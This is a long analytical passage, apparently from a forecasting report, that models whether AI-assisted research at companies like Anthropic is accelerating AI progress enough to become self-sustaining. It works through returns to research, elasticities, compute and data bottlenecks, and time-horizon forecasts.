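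Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from overall progress to the labour needed to produce it. If AI has doubled overall progress by improving methods, methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because improvements get harder to find, and notes that it closely matches the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

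The match is weaker support than it seems, because it depends on what happened to research compute. If Anthropic tripled its research compute, a threefold gain in effective labour would be enough to make methods improve three times as fast. Staff who reported twelvefold gains would then have greatly exaggerated.

METR's estimate comes closest to progress uplift because it measures how fast AI improves, so we don't have to convert it from individual productivity. But it includes every cause of the acceleration. To isolate AI's contribution, we can divide the current pace by what the pace would be without AI's share of the increase. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that share would be 1.2 times the earlier pace, so the uplift is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

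| Current pace compared with before October 2025 | Uplift if AI caused 80% of the increase | Uplift if AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Which of the last two columns to use depends on why Anthropic's researchers got more computing power. If the company gave it to them because AI had made experiments so easy to set up, AI caused that part of the acceleration too, and 80% is the better figure for the causal reading. If they would have gotten the chips anyway, 44% is better. A reasonable central estimate of Anthropic's progress uplift in October 2026 is between 1.3 and 1.7, but the uplift was lower if nostalgebraist is right about the training method.

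These uplifts are relative to a period when AI already helped somewhat. By the same conversion, the 1.3-fold gain that METR's respondents remembered from March 2025 would have made progress about 8% faster, so the 1.7 estimate rises to 1.8 when compared with no AI at all. The estimates also apply only to one company and to tasks with clear answers. Progress may have sped up less on open-ended work, where today's models most need to improve.

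To avoid double counting, this acceleration should be added only to forecasts based on the trend up to October 2025.

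## When faster research keeps accelerating itself

If Anthropic's progress uplift stayed between 1.3 and 1.7, ten years of work at the old pace would take about six to eight years. Forecasts of a much shorter wait assume the uplift will keep growing, because AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. The argument that such a process must keep accelerating is more than sixty years old.

### Better designers and harder designs

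In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a 2008 essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the engineers' brains don't improve along with their tools. When an AI improves its own design, the designer improves too. Yudkowsky expected that the improvements would either soon stop leading to further ones or build on one another at an accelerating rate. He thought steady growth unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

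Good left out the possibility that each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as productive at design as the one before. If each new design takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 75% as long to finish, and progress speeds up. If each takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down even though the designers keep getting better. Good assumed that progress would speed up, while Yudkowsky allowed for both cases but had no measurements to decide between them.

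In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing, and they work out what somebody would have to measure to tell. They call this self-sustaining acceleration rather than "recursive self-improvement", because some people apply the latter phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others only to full automation.

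### How research effort turns into progress

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles if researchers find a way to train an AI system to the same ability with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

Each link in the model is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in the input raises the output by about 2%, and doubling the input quadruples the output.

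Cunningham and colleagues take their equation for research from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones (the formula for partial automation came from a different economist, Benjamin Jones). If R is research effort, then:

improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and lower if the extra researchers repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

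With a positive β, progress at a fixed level of effort always fades. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern, and have kept up steady growth only by putting more and more effort into research. To keep the growth rate constant, effort has to grow fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty. The ratio between the two growth rates is the returns to research, r:

r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

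If r is 1, efficiency triples whenever effort triples. Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, if efficiency has been growing at a fairly steady rate.

### Closing the loop

The equation so far has no AI doing research. To add it, Cunningham and colleagues link efficiency to the ability of AI models, ability to research effort, and effort back to efficiency. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

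r × (elasticity of effort to ability) × (elasticity of ability to efficiency) > 1

If efficiency rises by 1%, the last two terms multiplied together give the percentage by which the better AI raises research effort. Multiplying that percentage by r gives the rise in efficiency that the extra effort can support without growth slowing down. If that rise is more than 1%, growth speeds up.

The table shows how many months each of five successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took six. Both λ and β are 1, and the number of people and chips stays fixed. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, where p is the product of the three terms.

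| Product | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 0.5 (fading) | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 67 |
| 1 (steady) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.5 (accelerating) | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Improvements get equally hard to find in every row, so diminishing returns alone don't prevent acceleration. When the product is 0.5, progress slows, but the five doublings still take about a third as long as they would without AI.

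In the last row, any number of further doublings would fit into about 20 months, so efficiency would become infinite by then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this impossible result, while most people use it for any AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because each trip around the loop takes time. For example, the 21st doubling in the last row would have to happen in about four hours. Unless the time per trip shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth may be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

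Acceleration can also start and then stop, because the elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the work it is good at until some other part of training limits progress, as in Amdahl's law.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues fill in the three terms as follows:

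- **Returns to research: about 1.** A 2024 estimate had algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. The staff of leading AI companies and the computing power for experiments were also roughly tripling.
- **Elasticity of ability to efficiency: about 6.5.** They define ability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each extra point multiplies ability by 2.7. Across past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency does the same.
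- **Elasticity of effort to ability: unknown.** Studies of how much AI helps researchers don't report their results in a form that gives this number.

The condition can still be solved for the missing term:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one ECI point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. When r is 1, each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least the same 15% for research to keep accelerating itself. One point is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

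To see whether AI is giving back that much, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI added nothing to productivity at the start of that period, and take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 for the end of it:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over 16 points.

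Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also needs computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1 times, or about 5% per point. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the staff were judging Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

A separate calculation suggests that the gain is not negligible. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A doubling would mean a gain of 4% per point, or a little over 2% after the same allowance for computing power. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

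The 9% is also an average over a period when AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is probably rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic's informal October poll fits this, as staff put their gain at about 12 times, three times the March figure. Each ECI point gained since Mythos Preview was worth more than 9% if the best internal model had gained fewer than about 13, and more than 15% if it had gained fewer than seven. But the poll was very rough, and these figures are again calculated as if labour were the whole of research effort.

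How much a company spends on running AI for research may be a better guide than its employees' impressions. In the model, one ECI point has the same effect as running about 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, a point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. For a point to raise it by 15%, running AI would have to take at least half the budget. The 15 to 30% range comes from 2023 research and may be out of date. No company has published the share of its research budget that goes to running AI, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

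### If AI did all the research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research as well as human experts. The group includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under full automation, a method that halves the computing power needed to run AI doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that better training methods help just as much by producing more capable researchers, though they call this potentially questionable. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so the last two terms of the condition multiply to 1 and acceleration is self-sustaining if r is above 1.

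They use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. These are quite uncertain. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and another goes as low as 0.38. Using the averages, the calculation goes like this:

1. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
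3. It takes 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. The direction of this result depends on r, but the timing also depends on the other figures. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

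| Assumption | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| As in the calculation above | 17 months |
| r is 1.9, with the same β | 9 months |
| r is 1.2, with the same β | 31 months |
| λ and β are both half as large, so r is unchanged | 32 months |
| Efficiency triples in the first year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 29 months |
| r is 1 or less | Never |

The fourth row deserves some weight. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make improvements 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate work, which would put λ below 1.

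The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew quickly over the same years as efficiency, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have needed the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, and the count depends on how they defined the area. Economists have tested the equation mainly on industries that grew a few percent a year, so it is a shaky guide to growth this fast.

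The calculation underestimates the speed of progress because it starts from today's pace, although full automation would begin with a sudden increase in the number of researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this increase separately from any later acceleration. Progress would become much faster as soon as the new researchers started work, and whether it then sped up further or slowed down would depend on r.

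### Partial and full automation

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI that does part of the research already sustains its own acceleration, while Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen if AI did all the research. At 9% per point, a 1% rise in efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.6%, compared with 1% under full automation. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation and accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

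The value of r also matters when automation is partial, because a higher r means AI has to contribute less for research to keep accelerating itself. The table gives the threshold contribution for several values of r.

| Returns to research | Basis | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate in Chan and colleagues | 13% |
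| 1.4 | Averages in Chan and colleagues | 11% |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate in Chan and colleagues | 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples | 7% |

The last row uses a 2026 estimate of progress across the whole process of making a model. In the last two rows, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison is rough, because Chan and colleagues count only labour as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. Effort has also probably been growing faster than threefold, which would lower the 2.1. But the 5% that remains after allowing for computing power is below the threshold in every row, so it is fairly likely that the loop was not self-sustaining when Anthropic's staff answered the March poll.

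Full automation could still be years away. *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises an earlier forecast by Tom Davidson, who researches AI and economic growth. Davidson estimated the time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human help.

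An AI that can do all AI research as well as the best experts already has much of what human-level AGI requires, so most of the wait for human-level AGI may be over by the time the 17 months begin. Acceleration after that point would shorten the time from human-level AGI to superintelligence more than the time from now to human-level AGI. The wait from today depends more on how strongly AI research accelerates itself while only part of it is automated.

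### The case from diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than the one between 9% and 15%. The model can produce a figure in that range under more modest assumptions about today's AI. If AI has doubled researchers' output instead of quadrupling it, Greenblatt's formula gives a gain of about 2.4% per point, so the loop would have to be six times stronger.

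Naam also argues, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money, and that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Smith also reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to Interconnects, using many AI agents at once will probably create a similar drag.

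The model already includes the rising difficulty of research through β, so that difficulty alone doesn't rule out acceleration. In the table of doublings, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, yet progress in the bottom row accelerates because AI adds research effort even faster. A sceptic therefore has to show that AI adds too little effort to keep up. Naam's best argument is his estimate of the loop's strength, which addresses this point but depends on the same uncertain figures as everyone else's.

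Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated now looks wrong. Less than two months after he made it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

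The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to sceptics by pointing to AI's rapid rise in mathematics. Patel argues that, like mathematics, AI research rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and has results that can be checked. This is a good argument that AI might soon match the best researchers, but it doesn't show that research by AI would yield enough to keep accelerating, which depends on r. Checking an idea in AI research can also be much more expensive than checking a proof, because it may require an experiment. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

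Cotra points out, in response to METR's result, that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more each year just to hold the new pace. Suppose that r is 1, and that efficiency would normally triple in a year because people and chips triple research effort. If efficiency grows at twice that rate, it rises ninefold in a year, so effort has to rise ninefold too. People and chips supply a factor of three, so if the doubled pace lasts, AI must be supplying another factor of three every year.

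Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it is doubtful that it compounds, because while the numbers of people and chips are still increasing, a loop too weak to sustain itself can also produce a lasting doubling.

### A shorter wait without runaway acceleration

When the product p is below 1, research doesn't keep accelerating itself, but AI still amplifies the growth that comes from people and chips. If they add to research effort at a steady rate, methods eventually improve 1 / (1 − p) times as fast as they would without AI. At 9% per ECI point, p is about 0.6, so methods would improve 2.5 times as fast. At 5%, p is about 0.3, and they would improve 1.4 times as fast.

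The next table shows how this changes the wait. It assumes that outside inputs triple research effort every year, that λ and β are both 1, and that better methods account for half of AI progress. AI's help starts at zero and grows as the models improve.

| Product | Eventual pace of AI progress | Ten years of work takes | Sixty years of work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 60 years |
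| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 8.4 years | 50 years |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 6.3 years | 35 years |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | Keeps rising | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |

A product of 0.6 eventually gives a pace close to the one METR measured at Anthropic, so the measurement doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. If ten years of work remain, a product of 0.6 saves almost four of them, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves less than one more year. Reaching 1 matters far more if sixty years of work remain, because going from 0.9 to 1 then cuts the wait from 13 years to about four.

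The figures for sixty years are optimistic in every row except the last two, since nobody could triple research effort every year for decades. Even the shorter waits depend on companies being able to keep adding chips at that rate, and on experiments not slowing the AI researchers down.

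## Limits set by computing power, data and the length of experiments

Testing most ideas in AI research requires training a model with the proposed change and comparing it with a model without it, which takes computing power and time. If an AI company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, it would have many more ideas but no more capacity to test them. AI systems doing the research would face the same limit, and they would also need chips to run on.

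AI companies spend most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that final training runs took 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Much of this spending is hard to avoid because companies have to test whether a new method still works at large scale, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains.

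### How far researchers can replace chips

Extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully and by keeping chips from sitting idle between jobs. The elasticity of substitution, used earlier to describe how far one research task can make up for another, also measures how far labour can make up for computing power. If it is 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips, while if it is 1 or above, there is no limit to what enough researchers could do with the same chips.

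Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and that labour then grows n times while computing power stays fixed. The standard formula for research output is:

output = (0.5 + 0.5 × n^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

When the elasticity is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of n.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
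| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between computing power and research labour. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in methods only about 30-fold. This would firmly limit an intelligence explosion, but a 30-fold speed-up would still greatly shorten the wait for human-level AGI.

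The exact elasticity matters much less when AI supplies only a few times as much labour as the human staff, unless the elasticity is close to 0. Greenblatt's formula, which assumes an elasticity of 1, implies that the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff would make AI progress 2.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, progress would be 1.5 times as fast.

### What four AI companies bought

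In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity, which is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. They used 27 observations of the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, they probably found it easy to replace one with the other.

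The estimate was 2.58, which means labour replaces computing power easily. But this version of the model assumes that a given amount of computing power was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014. The largest models grew enormously over that decade, and a test on a tiny model may not show much about a huge one.

Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which research depends on how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company can afford. These experiments have become more expensive. If computing power falls to a third of its former price while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 3.3 times as much. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without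 extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, AI that improves only its own software will eventually run out of experiments and slow down, unless research would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find such acceleration implausible.

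The gap between the two versions remained when they dropped the early years, dropped 2024 or used only DeepMind's data. But the case for easy substitution is less secure than the gap. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is too close to the threshold of 1 to show which side the true value is on.

The data are also poor. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and some of the pay figures come from job adverts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that everything other than the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't change the elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over time would, and Whitfill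 and Wu warn that such a shift could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, now call these findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments are enough

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study by Barnett of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. But people who build these models report that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in larger ones, so finding a good idea also requires computing power for larger tests of the ideas that fail.

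New methods also differ in how much they improve efficiency, which a count of them doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that an earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models needed to reach the same performance. Most single improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9.

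Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the size of training runs in 2023 gives these factors:

- 352 from the move to transformers;
- 3.7 from training smaller models on more data for the same computing power, a change known as Chinchilla scaling;
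- 2.6 from the improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale.

Multiplied together, the changes give a gain of about 3,360 times. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

If a method's advantage grows with scale, using it to train ever-larger models looks like steady algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything further. A series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. Some measured algorithmic progress therefore comes from buying more chips, and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that very small training runs may have become only 20 times more efficient over the whole period. That is a factor of about 1.3 a year, compared with 2.1 for developers who kept increasing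 the size of their runs.

Holding computing power at today's level would be less damaging than that comparison suggests, because today's level is already very high. A new design as good as the transformer could be useful at full size straight away. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers. The study also doesn't cover the training methods that produced reasoning models after 2023. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep efficiency growing at its past rate.

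### How to find out

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that more analysis of the existing data won't settle the debate. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also propose testing how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

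Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. A company could run a randomised trial with AI agents instead of people as the research labour. Or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they thought that twice the researchers would make little difference without more computing power, that would point to a low elasticity of substitution.

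Ho and Whitfill offer a rough correction to the estimates of returns to research. They put computing power at about two-thirds of research spending in leading companies. If the elasticity is 1 and companies spend efficiently, labour has a weight of only one-third. That weight reduces the average estimate of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used for fully automated research to about 0.5, which is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. Greenblatt's larger weight of 0.55 for labour reduces the 1.4 to about 0.8.

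Progress would still jump when research was automated. If labour has a weight of one-third, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make methods improve about ten times as fast, and the pace would then fade. But Chan and colleagues' 17-month path to a tenfold pace would not occur in this case, because it depends on research accelerating itself.

Tadepalli models only the chips that AI researchers run on, not the ones they need for experiments. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and that share would probably be lower if the model included experiments.

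### Data and the length of training runs

Training data could also hold progress back, now that companies have used nearly all the open text on the web. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, not better algorithms, may have driven most past progress in AI software. If so, AI that is good at inventing algorithms would speed up a smaller part of the work. Companies can also gain only once from filtering poor text out of web data.

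The proposed way around the shortage of data is to produce more. Cunningham and colleagues think that data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, and that AI could help build the simulated environments in which models practise. A reader of Interconnects argues that models can generate a nearly unlimited supply of useful mathematical problems. Generating data this way, like reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answer. A 2024 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data, which is some evidence that the shortage matters less than it seems.

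Time is a separate limit, because training a leading model takes months. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher still couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Suppose each generation of AI takes eight months, four for research and four for training. If AI did all the research instantly, training would still take four months, so progress would only be twice as fast.

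Forethought replies that better methods also shorten experiments and training runs, as they have in the past. If efficiency doubles, a company can train the same model in two months instead of four. But to halve the length of the run and also give the next model twice as much effective compute, efficiency has to quadruple. Shorter runs therefore mean a smaller improvement in each new model, unless efficiency is growing very quickly.

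Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper arguing that AI can become significantly more capable without expensive retraining. They also cite a forecast that the largest training runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027. That would help keep the cycle short, but companies could no longer increase training compute by lengthening runs, as they have before, and would need more or better chips to make up for it.

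### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that gains won't compound even if no single limit stops them. Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential because each additional agent and chip brings more repetition and waste.

This is partly because AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test. But a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and lowering its error doesn't guarantee that people will find it more useful. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training is in gaining the final 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. Lambert saw similar enthusiasm between 2017 and 2022 for AutoML, which used software to search for better network designs, and says AutoML never changed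 what researchers did.

People also have trouble keeping many agents busy. A researcher can get a lot from three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. Somebody also has to decide which projects get the chips. Lambert thinks this matters little while agents work on small improvements, but doubts that a company would let them use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision.

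Lambert borrows a broader argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote that a "complexity brake" makes further progress harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. As with Naam's argument from diminishing returns, AI might still add enough effort to keep up with the rising difficulty.

The best reply to Lambert is that AI could get more from the same chips by choosing experiments well and running them at a smaller scale. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

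Planning a whole study is harder. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that giving AI agents much faster chips for their research projects did not consistently improve the resulting papers. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents were weak at designing experiments, so better judgement would have helped them more than extra computing power. This suggests that AI had plenty of room to make the improvement the reply depends on, but had not yet made it.

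If a model a thousandth as large reliably predicted how a method would work at full scale, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this wouldn't change the elasticity. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. This may be possible even for methods whose benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage growing across models that were all tiny by current standards, although they already knew which design had succeeded.

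Lambert objects mainly to predictions of runaway acceleration, not to predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Lambert allows that AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers, a common informal standard for AGI, without a fast takeoff. That standard is lower than this report's definition of human-level AGI.

### If growth in computing power slows

So far the question has been whether AI could speed up research without more chips. A slower increase in computing power could also lengthen the wait directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate by how much. Their model works like this:

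1. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments, and the amount of computing power available for them sets the pace.
3. The time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the growth rate of one must be proportional to that of the other.
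4. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

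As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate, as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, but the larger uncertainty is in the second step. It assumes that research labour doesn't limit progress at all, so AI that adds labour can't speed up progress in this model. If labour does matter, AI's help would make up for part of the slowdown.

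The delays also depend on the starting point, and time horizons have grown faster since that forecast. The next table applies the same rule to the earlier extrapolation, which started from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. The table assumes that growth in computing power halves at the start of 2028.

| Target | Success required | Date if doubling every 4.3 months | Delay | Date if doubling every 7 months | Delay |
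|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 50% | July 2027 | None | April 2028 | 3 months |
| Work-month | 80% | May 2028 | 4 months | August 2029 | 19 months |
| Work-year | 50% | October 2028 | 9 months | May 2030 | 28 months |
| Work-year | 80% | August 2029 | 19 months | September 2031 | 44 months |

Recent progress has brought the nearer milestones so close that a slowdown in 2028 would hardly affect when AI reaches them. A slowdown would matter much more if human-level AGI requires AI to do longer tasks, work more reliably, or master abilities that are years behind its software skills.

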